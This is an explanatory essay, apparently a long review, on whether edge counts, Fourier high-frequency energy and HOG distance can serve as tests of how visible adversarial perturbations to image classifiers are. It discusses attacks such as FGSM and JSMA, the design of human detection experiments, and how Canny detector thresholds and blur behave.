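# Edge counts, Fourier high-frequency energy and HOG distance as tests of how visible adversarial perturbations are

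## Adversarial perturbations and what it means for one to be visible

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The adversarial perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first reported such examples for image-recognition networks and described the perturbation as "hardly perceptible". Later researchers kept this description, often without testing whether people could see the perturbation.

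*Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jang, Wu and Jha, 2017) opens with two pictures of a stop sign that look alike to a person. One is an ordinary photograph, and the other contains a small, precisely computed pattern that makes a particular neural network label it a yield sign. A driverless car that acted on that label could behave dangerously if it had no fail-safe, such as a map of known stop signs. Given a classifier F and an image x, the attacker wants a perturbation δ for which F(x + δ) differs from F(x) while x and x + δ "look the same" to a human observer. Anyone can check whether the labels differ by running the classifier, but checking whether the images look the same requires people or a proxy measure, which is a computed number that stands in for them.

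### The size of a perturbation

Let pixel brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores 256 levels, so the smallest change it can hold is 1/255, or one grey step. Researchers usually state the size of a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ as one of three norms:

- L0, the number of pixels that differ;
- L2, the square root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
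- L∞ (L-infinity), the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white produces an L2 norm of 1.0. An attacker who spreads the same L2 norm evenly over the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image changes each pixel by 1/28, or about nine grey steps. A single white dot and a faint speckle over the whole image can therefore have the same L2 norm, although their L0 norms are 1 and 784. Many attacks cap the L∞ norm at a chosen value, ε. At ε = 8/255, no pixel may change by more than eight grey steps.

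The image gradient is a property of the picture itself: the size and direction of the brightness change at a pixel. The simplest estimate subtracts neighbours. If I(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, then

Gx = I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y) and Gy = I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1).

The size of the gradient is √(Gx² + Gy²) and its direction is arctan(Gy/Gx). A pixel with a left neighbour of 0.2, a right neighbour of 0.8, and equal neighbours above and below has a gradient of size 0.6 that points right. A perturbation that raises the left neighbour by 0.05 and lowers the right one by 0.05 reduces the gradient's size to 0.5.

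Most attacks use a different gradient, that of the classifier's loss, which is the number that training reduces. For each pixel, the loss gradient indicates whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the loss.

### The attacks and the image sets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient: δ = ε · sign(∇J). The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers FGSM alongside projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller signed steps and brings the image back within the perturbation limit after each one. An older survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes an extension of FGSM called the momentum iterative method (MIM), which also repeats the signed step but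 carries the direction of earlier steps over into the next.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot and colleagues, 2015), makes large changes to a few pixels, choosing those that most raise the target label's score and lower the other labels' scores. The attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2015) searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. NewtonFool, by Jang and colleagues, also aims for a small L2 change. It steps in the direction that lowers the current label's probability fastest, and caps each step at a set fraction of the image's norm. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the chosen norm of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that falls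 to zero once the classifier outputs the target label.

Researchers often run these attacks on very small pictures. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 × 28 pixels. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains colour pictures of signs in 43 classes. The originals range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, but Jang and colleagues used a version rescaled to 32 × 32. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as trucks and horses. The network that Carlini and Wagner attacked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, about 87 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture has.

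### Three senses of "visible"

Researchers use three different tests to call an adversarial perturbation "visible" or "imperceptible". In a side-by-side test, the observer sees the original and the altered copy together and tries to tell which is which. Twenty-six volunteers did this with pairs of face photographs for *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025). In a single-image test, the observer sees a picture without its original and decides whether anything is wrong with it. Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) sorted 50 pictures this way, half of them altered. In a recognition test, the observer names the object in the picture.

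If nobody can tell the copy from the original side by side, then under the same viewing conditions nobody will find the copy odd on its own or fail to recognise an object they recognised in the original. The converses are false. JSMA on MNIST is an example. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reports successful attacks that changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average, each to full white. The digits are white on black, so changed pixels in the background appear as stray white dots, which hardly anyone would miss in a side-by-side test and most people would probably find odd in a single picture. Papernot and colleagues asked 349 online participants whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered ones as long as the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels). The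 researchers concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their data support only the narrower claim that people can still read the digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished more clearly between a perturbation that people cannot see and one that leaves the image readable. They called the perturbation imperceptibly small for a photograph with an ε of 0.007. For MNIST they used an ε of 0.25, about 64 grey steps, and said only that people can read such images without difficulty.

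A picture can also pass the single-image test but fail a side-by-side comparison. For example, a copy that is slightly darker all over looks like an ordinary photograph on its own, but the difference is easy to see next to the original.

The right test depends on the situation an attacker expects. A driver approaching an altered stop sign has no clean copy to compare it with, so the single-image test fits. The side-by-side test fits someone who checks a published picture against an archived file. Full-reference measures, which are computed from both images, correspond to the side-by-side test, and a large value does not necessarily mean that a person who saw only the altered image would notice anything. In the strict sense, a perturbation is "visible" if an observer detects the change, under stated conditions, in a side-by-side or single-image test, whether or not the observer recognises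 the object.

### How to measure a detection threshold

Psychologists measure visibility with forced choices. In the two-alternative version, the observer sees an altered image and an unaltered one and has to pick the altered one, even if the two look identical. Someone who sees no difference is right half the time. The experimenter repeats this at several strengths of perturbation and plots percent correct against strength. *PsyPhy* (2016), a framework for running such tests on both people and classifiers, calls this plot an item-response curve. The detection threshold is the strength at which the curve crosses an agreed level. With two alternatives that level is commonly 75%, midway between guessing and a perfect score.

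The test has to force a choice because people differ in how readily they report a faint impression. The volunteers who compared face photographs had a third option, "both images are the same", although every pair contained an altered picture. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so was always marked wrong, while one who guessed between the two pictures was right about half the time. The error rate therefore depends on willingness to guess as well as eyesight, and the score expected from chance is unclear.

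An opt-out is easier to justify in recognition tests. An observer who guesses among k possible labels is right 1/k of the time, so *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button to keep lucky guesses on badly degraded images from counting as recognition. However, the results then depend again on how cautious the observer is.

A score near chance means little without the number of trials. Guessing over 100 two-way trials has a standard error of five percentage points, so 55% correct is unremarkable. Over 10,000 trials the standard error falls to half a point, and the same score is clear evidence that observers see something. The detection experiment in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) used 50 people and many thousands of trials, enough for a score near chance to be informative.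 Altered pictures appeared equally often in the first and second positions, so guessing or habitually pressing one button would score 50% on average. Every tenth trial was a catch trial with two plainly different pictures, to identify anyone not paying attention. At the perturbation size the researchers labelled ε = 1, observers scored 51%.

Single-image tests need a different reference point, which is how often the same participants flag clean pictures. In *Pushing the Frontier*, participants flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 grey steps. If they also flagged 42% of the clean ones, they could not tell the two apart. Repeating pictures can also distort the results. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged sets of 50 pictures made up of ten originals, each shown clean and at four strengths of perturbation.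 A participant who remembered earlier versions could compare them with later ones, which would make the test partly side-by-side. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* avoids this by never showing a participant the same underlying picture twice.

A visibility threshold also depends on the viewing conditions under which it was measured. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had 38 people sit in a fixed chair 61 cm from a screen in a dimmed room and classify pictures that appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Each picture was 15.24 cm across and spanned 14.2 degrees of visual angle, the angle an object takes up at the eye. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to that size would have pixels 0.44 degrees wide, nearly the width of the full moon. At its original size, on a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, the whole picture would span about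 0.75 degrees, and a speckle that was obvious in the enlargement might blur away. Exposure time matters too, because a viewer can search a picture in half a minute but only glance at it in 63 milliseconds. Screen contrast and room light affect whether a viewer can see a difference of a few grey levels.

Studies that recruit people online, as the JSMA study did, give up control over most of this. Their scores are averages over many screens, rooms and distances. These averages may represent everyday viewing fairly well, but they do not give a threshold that another laboratory could reproduce.

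### Why norms are a poor stand-in

Such experiments are slow, whereas a norm can be computed in one line of code. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks use norms, acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and left the search for a better one to others.

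The main problem with a norm is that it ignores where in the picture the change falls. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, print one image with two kinds of noise, both at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.46 decibels. That ratio depends only on the mean squared pixel change, so on the same image equal ratios mean equal L2 norms, here a typical change of about 27 grey steps per pixel. Noise scattered evenly over the picture gives it an obvious grain, while noise that follows the picture's own structure is hard to see. The evidence is a printed figure that readers judge for themselves, but it agrees with what image-processing researchers have long observed. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, reproduce an older demonstration in which the same amount of noise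 is obvious in a smooth sky but hard to see in a field of rocks. Engineers who hide watermarks in pictures use the same effect. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a map of the just noticeable difference, which is the largest change at each pixel that people cannot perceive. The permitted change rises with the image gradient.

Norms can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of the whole picture can produce a large norm, because nearly every pixel near an edge takes a new value, yet a person would find the change almost impossible to notice. Tests with human observers, including those in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), have also found norms to be a poor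 measure of visibility.

Even with a better distance measure, one would still have to find the threshold at which a change becomes visible. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, scores its pictures with two measures designed to follow perception more closely than norms do. It does not call the perturbations imperceptible at any budget, because a low score indicates less measured distortion but does not establish that people can't see the change. Jang and colleagues looked for a replacement for norms among computer vision algorithms for tasks that people perform easily, such as finding edges.

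## The argument for using computer-vision algorithms as tests

Jang and colleagues explained why they borrowed from computer vision in a few sentences of their introduction and some short remarks on each measure. Put in order, their reasoning has three steps:

1. Some computer-vision algorithms carry out tasks that people find easy.
2. A change that people cannot see should leave the output of such an algorithm nearly unchanged.
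3. The amount by which the output changes is therefore a measure of how visible the perturbation is.

Unlike a norm, an edge detector responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, which matter a great deal to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* points out that removing a few important edges or corners can greatly change what people see in a picture even though the norm of the change is small, and a measure based on edges might detect such a change.

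### Whether the algorithms do what people do

The argument applies best to the edge count. The Canny edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply, and a person could do roughly the same by tracing outlines.

The argument fits the Fourier measure poorly. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, which people don't do by eye. Jang and colleagues based their justification for this measure on how attacks change a picture rather than on how people see. They argued that adversarial perturbations leave the picture's general shape alone and corrupt its details, so the strength of the fine waves in the perturbation indicates how much detail the attack has corrupted.

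A histogram-of-oriented-gradients (HOG) descriptor records, for each small patch of a picture, how much of the brightness change runs in each direction. Programs that detect pedestrians and other objects use it as input. Jang and colleagues reasoned that if two pictures have similar descriptors, a program that finds the object in the original will probably find it in the altered copy too. This tests machine recognition rather than visibility. The only metric the researchers mention in their closing remarks on limitations is edge detection, which suggests that they gave the edge count the most weight.

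An algorithm and a person may rely on different information even when they do the same task. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) reconstructed pictures from HOG descriptors to find out why object detectors make mistakes. One detector had labelled a patch of sea water as a car, and the picture reconstructed from that patch's descriptor did look like a car. The researchers also asked people to pick out chairs, either in reconstructions or in the original photographs. People were almost perfect with the photographs and clearly worse with the reconstructions, so the descriptor had discarded detail that people use.

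### What a low score implies

If step 2 is true, and an invisible change always leaves the output nearly unchanged, then a perturbation that changes the output a lot must be visible. But a perturbation that barely changes the output could still be visible. Jang and colleagues nevertheless treated lower scores as a sign of better perturbations.

All three measures can be zero for a perturbation that people can see. If the pixels of a picture all lie between 0 and 0.8 and 0.2 (51 grey steps) is added to every one, anyone who compared the two copies side by side would see that one is brighter. But the differences between neighbouring pixels are unchanged, so the HOG distance is zero, and so is the change in edge count if the detector's settings stay fixed. The perturbation's high-frequency energy is also zero because the perturbation is constant across the picture.

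These tests can also miss less artificial changes. Vondrick and colleagues note that an edge can move within one of HOG's patches without affecting the descriptor. They recovered several versions of a picture of a man from a single descriptor, with his head in slightly different positions. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) tests a related number, the sum of a picture's squared image gradients divided by the sum of its squared pixel values. Corbino added a smooth wave, up to 16 grey steps high, to a photograph of peppers, and the number stayed within 1% of its original value. He did not ask anyone whether they could see the wave, so the example shows only that gradual changes of that size barely affect the number.

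The same gap appears with GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI that is a much more capable stand-in for people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that change colours or regenerate parts of a picture instead of adding faint noise. Ratings from 346 participants showed that none of the six produced imperceptible changes. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered pictures from only four of them, so a researcher who relied on it alone might have judged the other two imperceptible.

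A low score can be evidence of invisibility without being proof, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how often visible perturbations also score low, which step 2 leaves out. Suppose that 95% of invisible perturbations leave the edge count unchanged. If 90% of visible ones do too, someone who started at even odds and saw an unchanged count should be only about 51% confident that the perturbation is invisible. If only 20% of visible ones do, the same person should be about 83% confident. Step 2 addresses only the 95% figure. To estimate the other, researchers have to collect perturbations that people can see and check how often the measure misses them.

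### Algorithms more sensitive than the eye

Step 2 can be false, because an algorithm may respond to differences that people cannot see. Some evidence supports it, however. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* shows a photograph of a panda under four attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, and the Canny edge map stays almost intact when the perturbations are small. But this is only one photograph, and other algorithms behave differently.

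Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, attacked HED, a neural network that finds edges nearly as well as people do. They compared its output on 200 photographs with outlines drawn by people, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises with true edges found and falls with false ones. HED scored 0.775 on the original photographs. When the attack could change each pixel by at most one grey step, which very few people could notice, the score fell to 0.720, and at four grey steps it fell to 0.636. So an algorithm can perform close to human level on a task people find easy and still respond to changes that people almost certainly miss.

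This refutes step 2 as a general rule, but step 2 may still hold for the Canny detector. Cosgrove and Yuille designed their perturbations to mislead HED itself, whereas Jang and colleagues compared attacks aimed at a classifier, so any effect on the edge detector was incidental. The Canny detector also follows fixed rules and has no trained weights for an attacker to exploit.

The reason to doubt HOG distance is clearer. HOG rescales the gradients in each neighbourhood so that dim and bright regions count equally. Vondrick and colleagues computed the descriptor for a photograph of a man in a dark room and reconstructed a picture from it. The reconstruction showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, in a background that is normally too dark to see. An attacker who changed that background slightly could produce a large HOG distance without any visible effect.

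Some researchers rely on step 2 being false. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial images that uses 51 features, including the share of an image's energy at high frequencies and statistics of its gradients and edges. Its premise is that adversarial perturbations are typically imperceptible but still distort these features measurably. To the extent that such a detector works on perturbations people cannot see, the features are unsuitable as tests of visibility. Corbino makes a similar case for his gradient number, which FGSM raised to 4.1 to 5.0 times its original value. His example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the perturbation changed pixels by up to 16 grey steps and he tested no observers. If people could see the speckle, step 2 would lead us to expect the rise.

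Researchers can make an algorithm less sensitive by changing its settings, but a low score is then weaker evidence that a perturbation is hard to see. For MNIST, Jang and colleagues searched by hand for Canny thresholds high enough to ignore small noise. They chose 600 for strong edges and 300 for weak edges, which count only if they touch a strong one. Their filter multiplies the change in brightness across a sharp, straight vertical boundary by four, so brightness on the usual scale of 0 to 255 has to jump by more than 150 to start a new edge. Anyone could see a grey smudge 100 levels brighter than the black background, but it would add no edge unless it touched an existing one.

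### Three meanings of "objective"

Jang and colleagues call their measures "objective". The word could mean any of three things:

- a computer calculates the measure, without human judges;
- the measure is independent of whatever the attack was designed to minimise;
- researchers have checked the measure against human observers.

Jang and colleagues use "objective" to mean independent of the attack's own goal. If they meant only that a computer can calculate the measure, every norm would be objective too, and objectivity would be no reason to prefer their measures.

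Comparing the visibility of two attacks' perturbations requires an independent measure, one that neither attacker tried to reduce, because an attack has an advantage on the quantity it minimises. Suppose one perturbation of an MNIST digit turns 32 black pixels white, as JSMA might, and another changes all 784 pixels by 0.07. The first has an L0 norm of 32 and an L2 norm of √32, or about 5.7. The second has an L0 norm of 784 and an L2 norm of about 2.0. The second perturbation is much smaller by L2, while the first is smaller by L0, and by an even larger factor. Each result mostly reflects what the attacker chose to keep small.

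None of the four attacks in the 2017 comparison was designed to preserve edge counts or HOG descriptors, so those measures are independent in this sense. High-frequency energy is less independent because it overlaps with the L2 norm, which DeepFool and NewtonFool are designed to keep small. Independence also depends on the attack, so the edge count would not be an independent test of an attack that minimised the edge difference.

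Being independent of the attacks removes one source of bias, but it does not make a measure valid. The number of pixels with an even grey level, for example, is also independent of all four attacks, and nobody would use it to judge visibility. Only tests with people can show that a measure of visibility is valid, and Jang and colleagues ran none.

Later researchers did run such tests on other measures. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* collected human ratings of how closely adversarial images resembled their originals, and used them to evaluate fifteen full-reference measures. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* measured when people could just notice a difference. None of the measures it tried matched their judgements. The closest, a norm that sums the cubes of the pixel changes, left a lot of the variation unexplained. *Perceptual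 Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to the two images, correlated well with how often people noticed the change.

A measure can pass such a test and still not be independent of the attacks it is used to compare. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* also introduced attacks that limit LPIPS directly, so comparing these attacks with others by LPIPS alone would favour them.

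### A weighted sum of measures

Jang and colleagues were cautious about their proposal. They called it a first step and left the search for better measures, perhaps using other vision algorithms, to future work. They also suggested combining several measures into one:

d(x₁, x₂) = w₁μ₁(x₁, x₂) + … + wₖμₖ(x₁, x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures, each μ is a measure such as the difference in edge count, and each w is a weight. They did not know what the weights should be and proposed learning them from studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. One way would be to show workers many pairs of pictures, record how often they notice a difference, and choose the weights that best predict their answers.

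This is the most promising part of the proposal, because it would tie the measures to human judgement. The weights would also have to put the measures on a common scale. On MNIST, average high-frequency energies ranged from about 5 to 50 while average HOG distances stayed below 1, so with equal weights the Fourier term would far outweigh the HOG term. But no choice of weights can recover information that all the measures lack. The evenly brightened picture scores zero on all three, so its weighted sum is zero whatever the weights.

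Jang and colleagues also suggested that attackers could minimise the weighted sum directly. The sum would then no longer be independent of the attack, so researchers would need another measure, or people, to judge the results.

### A different rationale: passing automated checks

Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, built an attack that minimises a weighted sum of this kind, with weights they fixed themselves. They defended the measures on different grounds. They distinguish image quality from visual perception, and accept the L2 norm as an approximation of the latter. They argue that a self-driving car may reject poor-quality camera images before trying to interpret them, and that it has no use for a human opinion of those images. An attacker therefore needs adversarial images that score well on the quality measures an automated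 system might apply.

This rationale does not depend on step 2, because a system that checks for tampering benefits from a measure that responds to changes people cannot see. However, Khormali and colleagues also say that better scores make adversarial images harder to distinguish from the originals, which reintroduces the claim about similarity that their rationale was supposed to avoid.

Their argument also depends on what information the automated system has. They cite face recognition, where developers have used image-quality measures to reject fake faces. But the measures they minimise are full-reference, meaning that they compare a picture with its original, and a car approaching an altered stop sign has no original. It could only check whether the edge count was normal for a picture of that kind. Edge counts vary a lot among clean pictures. For one class of traffic sign, Jang and colleagues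 found an average of 13.73 edges with a standard deviation of 6.65, so one or two extra edges would not stand out.

A system that had the original image could compare it with the suspect image pixel by pixel and detect any change. The three measures would help only if harmless processing, such as recompression, had also altered the pixels and the system had to distinguish those changes from an attack. Corbino's gradient number needs only the suspect image, so it is closer to the kind of check Khormali and colleagues have in mind.

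## Edge counts

John Canny published his edge detector in 1986. He designed it to find as many real edges as possible with few false ones, to place each edge close to its true position, and to mark each edge only once. Jang and colleagues chose it because it is one of the most popular and reliable edge detectors.

### How the Canny detector works

The detector takes a greyscale picture and processes it in four steps:

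1. It blurs the picture so that random noise creates fewer false edges. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the pixels around it, where a neighbour x columns and y rows away has a weight proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²). A larger σ, measured in pixels, means a stronger blur.
2. It estimates the image gradient with two Sobel filters. The horizontal filter subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right, does the same in the rows above and below, and adds the three differences, counting the middle one twice. The vertical filter works the same way on the pixels above and below. From the two results the detector computes the gradient's size and direction, and it rounds the direction to horizontal, vertical or one of the two diagonals.
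3. It thins the edges. A pixel keeps its gradient only if neither of its two neighbours along the gradient's direction (that is, across the edge) has a larger one. Otherwise the detector sets the gradient to zero.
4. It applies two thresholds. Pixels above the high threshold are strong edges, and the detector keeps them. It discards pixels below the low threshold. Those in between are weak edges, which it keeps only if they touch a strong one. In many versions a weak pixel kept in this way can save the next weak pixel along, so one strong pixel may preserve a long faint line.

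Suppose every row of a picture has the brightness values 0, 0, 100, 200, 200. Without any blur, the gradient size after step 2 (the Sobel response) is 400 at the second pixel, 800 at the third and 400 at the fourth. Step 3 keeps only the third pixel in each row, so the boundary becomes a vertical line one pixel wide. With thresholds of 300 and 600, the whole line is strong, so step 4 keeps it. The output is an edge map, a picture of the same size in which each pixel is marked as edge or non-edge.

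### Why the count might track visible change

People rely heavily on outlines to recognise things. A perturbation that draws a new outline should increase the number of edges the detector finds, and one that breaks or erases an existing outline should also change the number. Jang and colleagues therefore expected an indistinguishable perturbation to leave the count almost unchanged. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which proposes defences that give classifiers edge maps, relies on a similar assumption. It argues that an attacker would have to alter the edges to beat one of these defences, and that this would most likely cause visible structural damage.

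The Canny detector can respond to changes that people do not see. In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) added FGSM noise to brain scans and compared the edge maps before and after. They found the noise almost impossible to perceive in the scans but easier to see in the edge maps. They judged this from their own figure and did not test observers. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that an invisible change leaves an algorithm's output nearly unchanged, in this case the Canny detector's.

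This can happen because the detector uses thresholds. Under the MNIST thresholds (300 and 600), a straight vertical boundary is strong only if its step exceeds 150 grey levels. If the step is 149 levels along its whole length, every pixel on the boundary is weak and the detector marks no edge. Brightening the lighter side by two levels, a change hardly anyone could see, raises the step to 151, and the entire boundary appears in the edge map.

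### Contours and edge pixels

Researchers use "edge count" to mean either the number of edge pixels or the number of contours, which are unbroken chains of edge pixels.

Jang and colleagues define edges as pixels, but they appear to have counted contours. Their original MNIST pictures average 1.07 edges for the digit 1 and 2.23 for the digit 8. The outline of a handwritten 1 is dozens of pixels long, so 1.07 can hardly be a number of pixels, but it is consistent with a single closed contour around the stroke. The four digits that normally contain a loop (0, 6, 8 and 9) average between 1.56 and 2.23 edges, while the other six average between 1.07 and 1.36. This difference is also consistent with counting contours, because a loop adds an inner contour to the outer one.

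Khormali and colleagues define edges as sets of curved line segments, but report an average of 77.34 edges for the original MNIST images. No handwritten digit has 77 separate outlines, though the outlines of one digit could plausibly total 77 pixels in length. For GTSRB traffic signs, Jang and colleagues report averages of 10 to 18 edges for the six classes they tested, while Khormali and colleagues report 95.23 for their originals. Different detector settings probably explain some of the gap. Jang and colleagues also appear to have counted contours, and Khormali and colleagues pixels, but this is inferred from the sizes of the numbers, since both papers describe the measure simply as the number of edges.

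The two quantities can respond differently to the same change, as these constructed examples show:

| Change in the edge map | Contours | Edge pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A separate speck appears, with an outline of 8 pixels | +1 | +8 |
| A closed outline loses 2 pixels in one place | 0 | −2 |
| A closed outline loses 2 pixels in each of two places | +1 | −4 |
| An open line grows by 20 pixels | 0 | +20 |
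| A bridge of 3 pixels joins two outlines | −1 | +3 |
| An outline moves 3 pixels to the right | 0 | 0 |

A contour count is very sensitive to small gaps and bridges but does not depend on length. A pixel count does depend on length, and therefore on the picture's resolution. If a picture doubles in width and height, its outlines contain roughly twice as many pixels, but the number of contours stays about the same. A difference of three edges could therefore mean three new objects in a paper that counts contours, but only a slightly longer line in a paper that counts pixels.

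### Average counts and differences between images

Jang and colleagues described a measure that compares each altered picture's edge count with that of its original, but their tables give average counts for the originals and for each attack. Comparing these averages can hide large changes in individual pictures, because pictures that gain edges offset pictures that lose them.

Khormali and colleagues reported both kinds of number. Their results for MNIST, where the original images average 77.34, are below. FAQ is their own attack, shown here in the version that ignores edge counts.

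| Attack | Average count | Change in the average | Average difference per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.10 | −0.24 | 6.80 |
| MIM | 76.67 | −0.67 | 3.09 |
| PGD | 77.27 | −0.07 | 2.76 |
| C&W | 76.91 | −0.43 | 2.88 |
| JSMA | 79.33 | +1.99 | 3.83 |
| FAQ | 78.91 | +1.57 | 2.13 |

The difference per image ranks FGSM last of the six by a wide margin and FAQ first, whereas the change in the average ranks FGSM second best and FAQ second worst. FGSM's average barely changes because its gains and losses almost cancel. Over the whole set, images gained an average of 3.28 edge pixels and lost an average of 3.52, which gives a net change of −0.24 but a total difference of 6.80 per image.

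The same thing happens with larger photographs. On high-resolution photographs from Open Images, the momentum method (MIM) raised the average edge count by only 2.43, from 347.90 to 350.33, although the average difference per image was 13.94.

The average edge count cannot change by more than the average absolute change per image. A large change in the average therefore means that individual counts changed substantially, but a small one can result from large changes that cancel out. In the 2017 results for the digit 1, JSMA raised the average from 1.07 to 2.39, so the count changed by at least 1.32 per image on average. FGSM left the average at 1.07, which could mean that no image's count changed or that increases and decreases cancelled out. The standard deviations reported by Jang and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure how much the counts vary between images,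 not how much each image's count changed.

### What the thresholds let through

Without blur, a sharp vertical step of h grey levels has a Sobel response of 4h, so a plainly visible step of 100 levels is only a weak edge under the MNIST thresholds.

Edge counts with these thresholds also miss a lot of visible noise. If a perturbation changes no pixel by more than ε grey levels, the weights in the two Sobel filters limit the response on a flat background to √80 × ε, or about 8.9ε. The response cannot reach 600, the level needed to start an edge, unless ε is at least 67. The FGSM attack that Goodfellow and colleagues ran on MNIST used an ε of about 64. An attack of that strength could cover the whole background with obvious speckle without starting any edges there, though it might still alter edges around the digit.

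The edge count misses a stray white dot of the kind JSMA produces if the dot stands alone on a black background, but may register it if it has a white neighbour. The pixels beside an isolated white pixel have a Sobel response of at most 2 × 255 = 510, which is below the high threshold. Two white pixels, one above the other, produce a response of about 806, which is enough to start an edge.

For the traffic signs in GTSRB, Jang and colleagues set the thresholds for each picture at 0.67 and 1.33 times its mean brightness, because the size of the gradients depends on the picture's brightness and contrast. The thresholds are about 27 and 53 in a dark picture with a mean of 40, and about 121 and 239 in a bright one with a mean of 180. A step of 20 grey levels produces a gradient of 80 in both, which counts as a strong edge in the dark picture but not as an edge in the bright one. This partly matches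 human vision, since people tend to notice a given difference more easily against a dark background. But the eye responds to the surroundings of the step, whereas the rule uses the mean of the whole picture, so a faint mark in a dark corner of a bright photograph is tested against the high thresholds of a bright picture.

Under this rule, a perturbation can also change the edge count without changing any outline. Adding 51 grey levels to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels as they were. But it raises a mean of 60 to 111, and if the software recalculates the high threshold for the altered copy, the threshold rises from about 80 to about 148. The smallest sharp step that can start an edge then rises from 20 grey levels to 37, so some edges may vanish from the map.

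### What the blur removes

Blurring lowers the Sobel response to real edges as well as to noise. Khormali and colleagues used a σ of 2 pixels, which reduces the response to a sharp vertical step of height h from 4h to about 1.5h. Their thresholds were 0.6 and 0.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step has to be at least 0.53, or about 136 grey levels, to reach the upper threshold and start an edge. An isolated white pixel on black has a response of only about 0.08 after the blur, a tenth of that threshold.

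The same calculation suggests that Jang and colleagues used a weaker blur, or none, for MNIST. They list Gaussian blur as the detector's first step but don't give a σ for their experiments. With a σ of 2, a step from black to full white would have scored about 383, well below their high threshold of 600, so every digit would have had an edge count of zero. Both papers' thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing the blur used with them.

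A Gaussian blur weakens patterns with a higher spatial frequency, the number of repeats per pixel, more strongly. It multiplies the strength of a wave with frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²). Stripes that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, so a blur with σ = 2 multiplies their strength by exp(−4.93), or about 0.7%. If these stripes rise and fall by 100 grey levels, the blur reduces that to less than one grey level before edge detection. Stripes that repeat every ten pixels keep 45% of their strength under the same blur.

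A fine-grained perturbation can therefore be easy to see, at least in an enlarged picture, and barely change the edge count. FGSM still changed the MNIST counts by 6.80 per picture under this blur, presumably because the coarser parts of the perturbation remained and pushed borderline pixels across a threshold.

Even without a blur, the detector misses a chessboard pattern with squares one pixel wide. The Sobel filters compare the pixels on either side of a point and ignore the point itself. In this pattern those pixels are always equal, so the response is zero everywhere except perhaps at the picture's border. An attacker could replace a grey area with alternating black and white pixels without adding any edges inside it.

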